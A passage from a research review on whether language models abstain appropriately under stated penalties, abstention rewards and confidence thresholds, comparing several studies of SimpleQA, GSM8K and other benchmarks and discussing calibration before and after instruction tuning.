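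GSM8K provides little evidence of how models respond to penalties, because the models were right on 85% to 98% of the problems and most stated a confidence above 97%. Llama-4-Maverick had a policy consistency of 99.4% at the high penalties because it stated 99.9% confidence and answered, which it could also have done while ignoring the penalty.

GPT-5-nano was again the exception. It stated 81% confidence on GSM8K but was right about 96% of the time. Following its stated confidence at the high penalties would have lowered its normalized utility slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002. A model can therefore make better decisions than it would by following its stated confidence. This doesn't justify GPT-5-nano's decision to answer most questions on Humanity's Last Exam, where its stated confidence was far too high.

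### Telling the models to use their confidence

Wang and colleagues also tried a second version of the prompt, which told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were not confident enough, so as to avoid the penalty. Abstention, regret and policy consistency hardly changed on any of the three question sets, which suggests that the models had not failed only because nobody told them to connect confidence with abstention.

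Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of a deep tendency to answer, but two prompts are weak support for that. Neither version told the model to maximize its score, and both said "Provide your best answer in your own words". Abstaining disobeys that instruction, so every model had some reason to answer at any penalty. The second version also didn't define "confident enough", so a model could take it to mean 60% or 99%.

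With only 128 questions per penalty on Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, a rise of a few percentage points in the abstention rate could have gone undetected. This doesn't undermine the main finding, because a model like GPT-5-nano should have gone from answering nearly every question to abstaining on nearly every question as the penalty increased.

A more serious limitation, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measured a model's beliefs only by its verbal confidence. Its decisions might match an internal probability that it doesn't report more closely. It is also unclear how they scored abstentions. When a reply contained no confidence, the extraction step recorded a blank, and the paper doesn't specify how blanks were treated in calculating policy consistency or regret. This hardly matters for models that answered everything. It could matter for GPT-5-mini on Humanity's Last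 Exam, where the estimated abstention rate (31%) is higher than the policy consistency (25.6%), although nearly every abstention at those thresholds should have counted as consistent.

### Other penalty sweeps

The lack of a stated goal probably does not fully explain the flat curves. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models the penalty, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximize their expected score. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA (medical examination questions). The penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100, which imply thresholds of 50%, 83%, 96% and 99%, and a control prompt had no penalty.

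The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. A model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages 0.4 points per question at a penalty of 5, −1.6 at 25 and −9.1 at 100. So answering everything is a good policy at the two lower penalties and a bad one at the two higher ones, but abstention rates stayed near zero at all four. Models that reason before answering, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better, and some became less accurate as the penalty rose.

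Mohamadi and colleagues argue that the format of the prompt can't be the main cause, because the failure recurs across models, sizes and penalties. But a prompt that discourages abstention could affect every model in the same way, so ruling that out requires testing different prompts.

An earlier study did find some response to the stated penalty. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with options A to D and a scoring rule. The prompt told them to score as high as possible and said they could either answer with a letter or refuse by writing "N". The models reasoned in writing before responding. Each of the main settings specified one score for a right answer and another for a wrong one, with 0 for a refusal.

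| Right answer | Wrong answer | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 89% |
| +1 | −4 | 80% |
| +4 | −1 | 20% |
| +8 | −1 | 11% |

With four options, a model should never refuse under the last two rules, so these settings can expose a model that abstains too much.

According to Moon's summary of the results, frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but less than a score-maximizing agent would. They decided better when the researchers posed the choice on its own, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and comparing expected scores. This suggests the models could do the steps separately but often failed to combine them. It fits Moon's own finding that small models compare a probability with a threshold better when the prompt contains no question.

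Moon also tried the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which states a threshold of 75% together with a penalty of 3. The 12 small checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions, compared with 20% when the prompt gave the threshold and an equivalent reward for abstaining. Adding a penalty therefore did little at this threshold, but Moon didn't test the wording at others, so the result doesn't show how abstention changes as the penalty rises. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kim and Jung that used multiple-choice questions with no valid option. In that study, an instruction to abstain affected how often models abstained more than the size of the penalty did.

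### Paying for "I don't know"

In the sweeps so far, abstaining earned nothing. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, paid the model for it. Their prompt combines three things:

- a request for a confidence between 0 and 1
- a stated score for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know"
- five short norms, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and an abstention earns r, the model should answer when its confidence is at least (r + L)/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, an abstention reward of 0.2 implies a threshold of 60%, and a reward of 0.8 implies 90%. With no penalty, the threshold equals the abstention reward.

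The main test used 14,267 short questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and things. A model that said "I don't know" also had to give its best guess in the same reply, so that the researchers could see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. They ran the full range of rewards on GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model abstained. In the rows with no reward, the prompt didn't mention a score for abstaining, and the implied threshold assumes that score was 0.

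| Penalty | Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini, with norms | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini, with norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | 12.2 | – | 30.2 | – |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 23.3 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 43.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 23.6 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 45.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 26.5 | 37.5 | 37.0 | 43.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 26.3 | 32.8 | 38.6 | 43.8 |
| 1 | none | 50% | 15.2 | – | 32.2 | – |
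| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 31.2 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 70% | 31.1 | 43.6 | 37.9 | 46.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 80% | 31.8 | 40.9 | 38.0 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 35.2 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 45.6 |

With a penalty of 1, introducing a reward of 0.2 doubled GPT-5 mini's abstention rate, from 15% to 31%, but raising the reward further had little effect. Between rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, abstention rose by another 4 points without the norms and fell by 1.6 points with them. With the norms, it fell by 4.1 points between rewards of 0.4 and 0.8. Over 14,267 questions, that drop is about seven standard errors, even if we treat the two runs as independent samples, so it is too large to explain by chance in the choice of questions.

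The table also includes prompts that use different rewards and penalties to imply the same threshold. Without the norms, GPT-5 mini abstained on 26.5% of questions when a reward of 0.6 and no penalty set the threshold at 60%, but on 31.2% when a reward of 0.2 and a penalty of 1 set the same threshold. It also abstained less at an 80% threshold with no penalty (26.3%) than at a 60% threshold with one. A model that worked out the threshold and applied it would show neither difference. GPT-5 mini seems to respond more to the presence of a penalty and a reward than to the threshold they imply.

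Without the norms, 60% of GPT-5 mini's answers at the 90% threshold were right, so each answer earned an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, less than the 0.8 it would have earned by saying "I don't know".

#### Extreme scores

Zong and colleagues also raised one score at a time to an extreme value, again using GPT-5 mini without the norms. The abstention rates below are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that the model withheld.

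| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 31% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 25% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 31% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 57% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 did not change abstention, which agrees with RiskEval, although this prompt rewards abstaining. A reward of 40 for abstaining had a much larger effect, but the model still answered 43% of the questions, even though a correct answer would earn 39 points less than "I don't know". Zong and colleagues conclude that abstention is far more sensitive to the reward than to the penalty. However, abstention changed little between rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. Moon interprets the results similarly, arguing that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns.

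#### A second instruction in the same prompt

The prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" if it *truly* didn't know, a separate rule that conflicts with the scores. A model that is 70% sure of an answer wouldn't normally be described as truly not knowing, but it should abstain at a threshold of 90%. If the model followed this rule instead of the scores, its abstention rate would stay flat as the reward rose, and the observed rate was nearly flat.

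Other parts of the wording changed abstention more than the size of the reward did. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, GPT-5 mini abstained on 44% of questions under the full prompt. Removing the norms lowered this to 31%, and removing the request to state a confidence raised it to 75%. With a plain prompt that merely allowed "I don't know" as an answer, GPT-5 mini abstained on 71% of questions and Llama 3 8B on 99.8%.

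Under the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. Zong and colleagues extended the test to five models and three question sets, including TriviaQA and a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. In all 15 combinations, adding a reward raised the share of wrong answers that the model withheld, and adding the norms raised it again. The prompts therefore made models more selective, though the size of the reward made little difference.

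#### Gaps in stated confidence

GPT-4o mini's nearly flat rates may be consistent with following the threshold rule. Most of the answers it gave had a stated confidence of 0.9 to 1, and most of the guesses it made after abstaining had a confidence near 0.3 or 0.5. If hardly any answers fall between 0.5 and 0.9, even a model that followed the rule perfectly would change few decisions as the threshold rose from 60% to 80%. This explanation is less plausible for GPT-5 mini, which gave answers across much of the confidence range when there was no reward for abstaining.

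The decision may have caused the gap. GPT-4o mini stated its confidence in a guess only after writing "I don't know", and a high number would have contradicted that answer. Measuring confidence before the decision, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would show whether the gap was already there.

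## Frontier models told how answers will be scored

A prompt can state both the confidence threshold and the scores, so that the model doesn't have to calculate one from the other. Kalai and colleagues tested prompts of this kind in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2.)

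Each prompt gave the question and then a rule in square brackets, whose wording Moon reused and reprints. For a 75% threshold, the rule began "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and added that an abstention would count as 75% correct. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, which leads to the same decisions as 1 for a right answer, a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. The other thresholds were 0%, 50% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1 and 9. The 2025 proposal had stated the penalty for a mistake instead of a reward for abstaining.

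Kalai and colleagues also asked the questions without stating a scoring rule. Because the models hadn't been shown a penalty, the same answers could be scored at every penalty. GPT-4.1 graded the replies with SimpleQA's template, which can count a vague reply as an abstention. When Moon used the same template on small models, 12.7% of replies abstained in their first sentence. The grader counted another 7.7% as abstentions even though their first sentence didn't abstain.

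### More abstention, but scores below zero

All four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. The table gives the scores Moon quotes from the *Nature* paper, both as quoted and converted to the scale described in the prompt.

| Model | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 | Prompt's scale, 75% threshold | Prompt's scale, 90% threshold |
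|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 67% | 77% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 70% | 80% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 75% | 90% |

The last two columns also limit how accurate the answers could have been. On the prompt's scale, a model's score is a weighted average of the accuracy of its answers and the threshold t, which is the credit for each abstention. If the score is below t, the accuracy can be no higher than the score. At the 90% threshold, therefore, at most 75% of Gemini's answers and at most 80% of Claude's were right. A calibrated model that followed the rule would have been right on at least 90% of its answers.

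The scores also put bounds on the error rates. To average −1.50 with a penalty of 9, Gemini must have answered between 17% and 25% of all the questions incorrectly. The rate would be 17% if none of its answers were right and 25% if it never abstained. The same calculation gives 15% to 23% for GPT-5, 13% to 22% for Grok 4 and 11% to 20% for Claude.

The larger penalty alone could account for the drop in Gemini's score from −0.05 to −1.50, so the drop doesn't show that Gemini made worse decisions at the higher threshold. A model that gave the same replies at both thresholds, with 67.5% of questions right, 24.2% wrong and 8.3% withheld, would score −0.05 with a penalty of 3 and −1.50 with a penalty of 9. The models' abstention rates show that they responded to the higher threshold, while the scores show only that the response was too small.

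### How much of the rise is a response to the number?

Unlike the other rules, the 0% rule instructed the model never to abstain and to make its best guess if unsure, and stated that an abstention would count as incorrect. Moving from 0% to 50% therefore replaces a ban on abstaining with an instruction to abstain in some cases. A model that followed the ban but ignored every percentage would still abstain more at 50% than at 0%.

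Moon's results for 12 small checkpoints show that that first step can be misleading. With the same wording, their average abstention rate fell as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. But if they had obeyed the ban on abstaining at 0%, a straight line fitted to the rates at all four thresholds would still rise by about 20 percentage points.

The frontier models did better than that. Comparing the two experiments, Moon notes that these models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, where the prompts differ only in the number. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error for a 40% abstention rate over 4,326 questions is about 0.7 percentage points.

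Still, the three thresholds from 50% upward allow only two comparisons between one threshold and the next. Abstention could dip unnoticed at untested thresholds such as 60% or 80%, and three points are too few to show where a model with a given confidence switches from answering to abstaining.

Without a confidence for each question, the *Nature* experiment can't show why the models responded too little to the rising threshold. They may be overconfident, or they may have accurate confidence but raise their own threshold too little, for example from 50% to 65% when the prompt raises the stated one from 50% to 90%. Either kind of model would abstain more as the stated threshold rose, and either could score below zero, but recalibrating confidence would help only the overconfident one. Asking the same four models for their confidence in a separate prompt, without the scoring rule, would largely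 distinguish the two explanations.

Nor do rising totals establish a single switch on each question.

### Asking each question twice

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple method for reducing errors, which they call a consistency mitigation. The model answers the same prompt twice, and if the two replies disagree, the final reply becomes "I don't know". According to the guide to their code, this check runs with and without the scoring rule, so it provides a comparison at every penalty.

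Suppose a model answers a question with the right name 60% of the time, one particular wrong name 30% of the time, and a different wrong name each remaining time. If the two replies are independent, both are right with probability 0.6², or 36%, and both give the same wrong name with probability 0.3², or 9%. The other 55% of the time, the replies differ and the check abstains. Accuracy among the answers given rises from 60% to 80%.

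| Penalty | Expected score, one reply | Expected score, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.60 | +0.09 |
| 9 | −3.00 | −0.45 |

With no penalty, the check can only lower the score, because withholding a wrong answer gains nothing and withholding a right one loses a point. A developer who judged models by accuracy alone would reject it, which fits the argument in the *Nature* paper's title. With a penalty of L, the check raises the score if more than 1 in L + 1 of the withheld answers would have been wrong. This threshold is 1 in 4 for a penalty of 3 and 1 in 10 for a penalty of 9.

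This is a low bar for the frontier models. At the 90% threshold, at least a fifth of their answers were wrong, so withholding some answers at random would have raised their scores on average. Withholding a random fifth of Gemini's answers, for example, would be expected to raise its score from −1.50 to −1.20. A higher score with the check is therefore not, on its own, evidence that disagreement identifies the wrong answers. To show that, the check has to score higher than withholding the same number of answers at random.

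The check doesn't make a model follow the threshold either. When the prompt contains no scoring rule, the check withholds the same answers at every penalty. When the prompt does contain one, the check can distort how much abstention rises with the threshold, provided that a name in one reply and "I don't know" in the other count as a disagreement. A model that abstains at random on 20% of questions at one threshold and 40% at another would, with the check, abstain on 36% and 64%. The rise grows from 20 points to 28 without any change in how the model decides. For a model that goes from 70% to 90%, the rise would shrink from 20 points to 8. Anyone measuring the effect of the threshold should therefore use single replies.

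### Can the published code count reversals?

The design is well suited to testing whether a model switches from answering to abstaining only once as the threshold rises, because every model is asked every question twice at every threshold. Including the prompts without a rule, that comes to about 43,000 replies per model. The notebook saves each reply to disk, which the guide says is convenient for any analysis that leaves the prompts unchanged. One could therefore use the saved replies to count how often a model abstained at 50% and answered at 75%.

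However, the notebook saves replies on the computer of whoever runs it. According to the guide, the folder contains the notebook and a small program for querying the models, so an outsider will probably have to pay for new replies. The original run cost $2,778.56, including the grading. Claude Opus 4.5 was by far the cheapest of the four models, at $154.40 plus its share of the grading, so someone could repeat the whole procedure on one frontier model for around $200.

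Having two replies to each question at each threshold also shows how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose 300 questions change from abstaining to answering between the two runs at 75%, while 500 do so when the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. Chance alone can't explain a difference that large, so the higher threshold must have made the model less likely to abstain on some questions.

The noise could be large. Moon asked four small models the same 100 questions five times each at a threshold of 75%, with random sampling. OLMo 2 made the same decision all five times on 82 questions, Tulu 3 on 79, SmolLM3 on 67 and OLMo 3 on 45. Frontier models may be more consistent, but that needs checking.

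### Why the experiments disagree

In both the *Nature* experiment and the percentage-threshold experiment, abstention rose with the threshold, but the answers were much less accurate than the threshold required. In Phase 4 of the *Nature* study, by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on roughly 85% of questions at a threshold of 90%, and about 75% of its answers were right. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, it would have averaged 0.15 × (0.75 − 0.25 × 9), or about −0.2 points per question, so it too would have scored lower than a program that always abstained.

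These findings conflict with two sets of results that show flat curves. Wang and colleagues found that large models hardly responded to penalties, and Mohamadi and colleagues, who ran a similar test, call frontier models "effectively penalty-blind". Moon's small models hardly responded to the same rule that the frontier models partly followed.

| | Kumaran and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Moon |
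|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | Threshold | Threshold, reward for abstaining | Penalty | Threshold, reward for abstaining |
| Questions | SimpleQA with four options | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA, GSM8K | TriviaQA, PopQA, SimpleQA Verified |
| Form of the reply | One digit | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Confidence | Rated silently | Not requested | Stated in the reply | Requested separately |
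| Models | GPT-4o, three open models | Four frontier models | Ten, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash | Open models, 3B to 32B |
| Abstention as the threshold rises | Rises | Rises | Nearly flat | Flat or falling |

#### An instruction with a number in it

Among the larger models, the results correspond closely to whether the prompt stated a confidence threshold. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to withhold any answer below a stated confidence percentage, as did Kalai and colleagues. Wang and colleagues stated only the scores. They deliberately left out the threshold to test whether models adapt by themselves, rather than whether they can follow a given rule. Even their second prompt gave no number for "confident enough".

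Large models may thus follow an instruction that states a percentage but make little use of scores from which they could calculate one. Consistent with this, Zong and colleagues found nearly flat rates for GPT-5 mini, using prompts that also stated only the scores.

This explanation is still conjecture for large models, because none of these experiments gave the same large model both kinds of prompt on the same questions. The rule in the *Nature* experiment doesn't settle it, because it has one sentence giving an instruction and another stating a score, and a model could obey the instruction while ignoring the score. Testing each sentence separately would show which one the frontier models respond to.

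Moon tested one small model, the released OLMo 3 7B, with prompts that stated the threshold and prompts that stated only a penalty. When the prompt stated the threshold, the model abstained on 79% of questions at 50% and on 62% at 75%. When the prompt stated only penalties of 1, 3 and 4, which imply thresholds of 50%, 75% and 80%, the model abstained on 60%, 58% and 54%. Abstention fell as the threshold rose in both cases, so this model's problem was evidently not that it had to derive the threshold. These figures count only replies that abstain in their first sentence, and the figures for stated thresholds come from a larger set of questions.

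#### The wording of the opt-out

The same OLMo 3 model's abstention rate varied widely with the wording of the prompt, even with the threshold fixed at 75%. It abstained on 98% of questions when a paraphrase told it to reply "I don't know" below 75% confidence and stated the point values, but on 7% when another told it to answer only if more than 75% sure and otherwise to abstain. Asking it to keep the reply to a few words lowered the rate to 3%.

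Researchers have tested the effect of wording, but mostly on how often models abstain at one threshold. Wording can explain why abstention rises in one experiment and stays flat in another only if it changes how steeply abstention rises with the threshold. Testing this requires several wordings at several thresholds. The best evidence that wording can have this effect comes from the paraphrases Kumaran and colleagues tried on Gemma. Nobody has shown the same for a model that ignores penalties. The standard prompt used by Wang and colleagues is an obvious one to reword for that test.

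#### Answer format and difficulty

Multiple choice alone can't be the explanation. The frontier models responded to the threshold when answering in free text, and the models Wang and colleagues tested didn't respond to the penalty on GPQA, which is multiple choice. The multiple-choice format may still help, but no experiment here varied only the format.

GSM8K was easy for most models, which helps to explain the flat curves there. This does not explain GPT-5-nano's behavior on Humanity's Last Exam, where its stated confidence was low.

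The frontier models might have responded because SimpleQA is hard but answerable. To compare them with small models on similar material, Moon took 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and used the *Nature* wording.

| Model | Abstained, no rule | Abstained, 75% | Abstained, 90% | Score, penalty of 3 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 20% | 88% | 86% | −0.36 | −1.17 |
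| Tulu 3 8B | 4% | 24% | 22% | −1.95 | −6.17 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 6% | 18% | 20% | −2.27 | −6.65 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2% | 11% | 12% | −2.47 | −7.33 |

Adding the rule made all four models abstain more, but none abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, and Tulu 3 abstained detectably less. So neither this kind of question nor this wording is enough to make abstention rise with the threshold. The table also shows that a model can score well without following the threshold. OLMo 3 abstained on nearly every question, so it lost few points and scored about as well as the frontier models at a penalty of 9. But its abstention didn't rise with the threshold, and all 24 answers it gave at 75% were wrong.

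#### Newer or larger models

The questions and the rule were very similar, so the difference between Moon's results and the *Nature* results probably lies in the models, though it is unclear what about them matters. Being newer isn't enough, because GPT-4o responded to a stated threshold while the much newer GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash did not respond to penalties. The reason could be size, since those two are smaller relatives of models that responded in the *Nature* experiment, or it could be the prompt.

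Moon's test that supplied the probability of being correct gives some evidence on model size. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, OLMo 2 scored 0.01 at 7B and 0.25 at 32B, and Qwen3 scored 0.15 at 8B and 0.46 at 14B. From OLMo 3 7B to OLMo 3.1 32B, the score rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. The larger models used the threshold better when given the probability, but they still hardly responded to the threshold when they had to judge their own answers. If size is what matters, most of the benefit must come at sizes larger than those Moon tested.

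Reasoning in writing before answering may also help models adjust to a scoring rule, but the tests so far suggest that it isn't enough. Two of the models that ignored penalties in Wang and colleagues' experiment reason first. Moon gave the *Nature* rule to OLMo 3 Think, which also reasons first, on 100 questions. Its abstention rate rose from 35% at a threshold of 75% to 38% at 90%, but the count included replies that hit the length limit before the model finished thinking. Without those replies, the rate fell from 18% to 16%.

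#### Stating a confidence in the same reply

A model may abstain less when it can write "60% confident" next to its answer, because that already warns the user. This could help explain the flat curves, since both prompts that Wang and colleagues print include a request for a confidence level, whereas the *Nature* rule doesn't. Zong and colleagues tested part of this idea and found that GPT-5 mini abstained far more often when they dropped the request. But they did this with only one combination of scores, so it remains conjecture that the request also makes a model less sensitive to the penalty.

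One experiment could test several of these explanations together. It would give GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini two rules, one that names the threshold and one that states only the penalty, each with and without a request for a confidence. With 1,000 SimpleQA questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, this would produce 24,000 replies, a little over half the number the published notebook collects from a single model.

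## Pretrained models compared with instruction-tuned models

No published study appears to have run the same threshold sweep on both a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. The main studies of stated thresholds and penalties tested only tuned models, so they can't show whether tuning made abstention more consistent or less. The remaining evidence is indirect and mostly concerns calibration.

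Moon came closest, by testing a checkpoint of SmolLM3 3B from mid-training, the last stage before instruction tuning. With the plain prompt, it abstained on 72% of questions at the 50% threshold and 73% at the 90% threshold. At the 75% threshold, with a penalty of 3, it averaged +0.16 points per question, while all 12 tuned checkpoints scored below zero. But 99% of its replies hit the length limit, and its positive score came from unfinished replies that the grader counted as abstentions. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, only 8% of replies hit the limit, and abstention fell to 10% at the 50% threshold and 6% at the 90% threshold. The difference between the two checkpoints mostly reflects whether the model had learned to reply briefly.

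### Pretrained models' confidence in their own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and five worked examples in the prompt improved their calibration further.

For open questions, a model first wrote an answer and then judged whether it was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples, but reasonably calibrated with 20. The examples did much less to improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, much of which was already present without them. When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer a probability above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers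 in general.

In a test closer to abstention, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Giving it 20 worked examples didn't help. Choosing "none of the above" means asserting that the other options are wrong, which is different from admitting uncertainty. Still, the result suggests that a pretrained model may not use an opt-out option properly even if its probabilities for ordinary answers are well calibrated.

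*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later extended the calibration result to free-form answers. It measures confidence in the meaning of an answer, so different wordings of the same answer count together. Nearly all the pretrained models it tested were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. On mathematics problems, they became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. A pretrained model's calibration therefore depends on how it answers, so a comparison with a tuned model has to make both answer in the same way.

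### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known comparison of one model before and after tuning, and is the source of the two plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the claim that tuning can worsen calibration even when accuracy improves.

Later comparisons of open models found the same pattern. They usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives these figures for MMLU-Pro, the set of hard multiple-choice questions that Kumaran also used.

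| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

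If the tuned Gemma 3 27B was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 96% (47.8% plus 48 points), so most of its answers would have had a confidence above 90%. If it had compared that raw confidence with a stated threshold, it would have answered nearly everything until the threshold was very high. Under the first prompt Kumaran and colleagues tried, the tuned model behaved similarly, rarely abstaining below a threshold of 80%. But a paraphrase of that prompt made it abstain much more, so inflated confidence can't be the whole explanation.

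Other comparisons show a smaller loss of calibration. Across six pairs of pretrained and tuned models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. Some of the apparent effect of tuning may therefore come from the chat format used with tuned models.

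Some stages of tuning harm calibration more than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had preference optimization, which trains a model towards the replies that raters prefer. The version with preference optimization was significantly miscalibrated. Moon found that preference optimization increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions in all four model families, by an average of 9.3 points, while accuracy hardly changed.

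Supervised fine-tuning can cause overconfidence too. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found this overconfidence in open models trained on different sets of example replies, and suggests that the cause is a mismatch between the training examples and the test questions. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced calibration error in every model tested and barely affected accuracy. Loss of calibration is therefore a common but avoidable result of teaching a model to follow instructions.

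Some researchers use the pretrained model to correct the tuned one. *SupportCal* (2026) adjusts the tuned model's probabilities towards those of its pretrained version, with a single temperature and without access to the correct answers. *BaseCal* (2026) does something similar with the model's internal activations.

### Stated confidence in tuned models

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other models tuned with human feedback to state their confidence, as an alternative to using the damaged token probabilities. On three question sets, including TriviaQA, the stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the token probabilities and often halved the ECE.

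More recent results are less encouraging. Nine of Moon's 12 tuned checkpoints gave a confidence of at least 90% for at least 84% of their answers, although the checkpoints got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

Their finding doesn't contradict Tian and colleagues, because calibration and ranking are different properties. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its stated confidence ranks answers no better than chance. If it used that confidence to decide when to abstain, it would answer every question at thresholds up to 60% and none at higher thresholds. Better calibration alone therefore wouldn't make a model abstain on the right questions.

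### When the order of confidence survives

Overconfidence alone doesn't disrupt the order in which a model abstains as the threshold rises. Suppose tuning raises a model's well-calibrated confidence in three answers from 50%, 70% and 90% to 80%, 90% and 97%. The tuned model would still withhold the first answer at a threshold of 85% and the first two at 95%.

Now suppose tuning changes the confidences to 90%, 80% and 97%, which reverses the order of the first two answers. Any threshold high enough to withhold the first answer, the one most likely to be wrong, now withholds the second as well. Raising the threshold would still never lower the abstention rate.

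Kadavath and colleagues found early evidence that much of the damage tuning does to calibration is a change of scale. Their model tuned with human feedback was very poorly calibrated, but dividing the scores behind its probabilities by 2.5 largely fixed this on three question sets. They warn that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that one constant can't fix.

Changing the temperature preserves the order of the options within a question. With more than two options, though, it can change how questions rank by confidence, as this example shows.

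| | Probabilities of the four options | Top probability before sharpening | Top probability after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Question 2 | 0.45, 0.19, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The sharpening raises each probability to the power of 2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Dividing the logits by 2.5 would undo this distortion. The two questions swap places in the confidence ranking because only the first has an option nearly as probable as its top one. Kumaran and colleagues' claim that temperature scaling preserves the ranking is therefore exact for two options but only approximate for the four they used.

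#### Evidence from chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether 14 tuned models gave higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones on five multiple-choice sets. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. Even so, the probability of the chosen letter distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.71 for Llama 3 8B. Falcon 7B, the weakest model, averaged 0.52, barely above chance. More accurate models had higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83) but were not clearly better calibrated.

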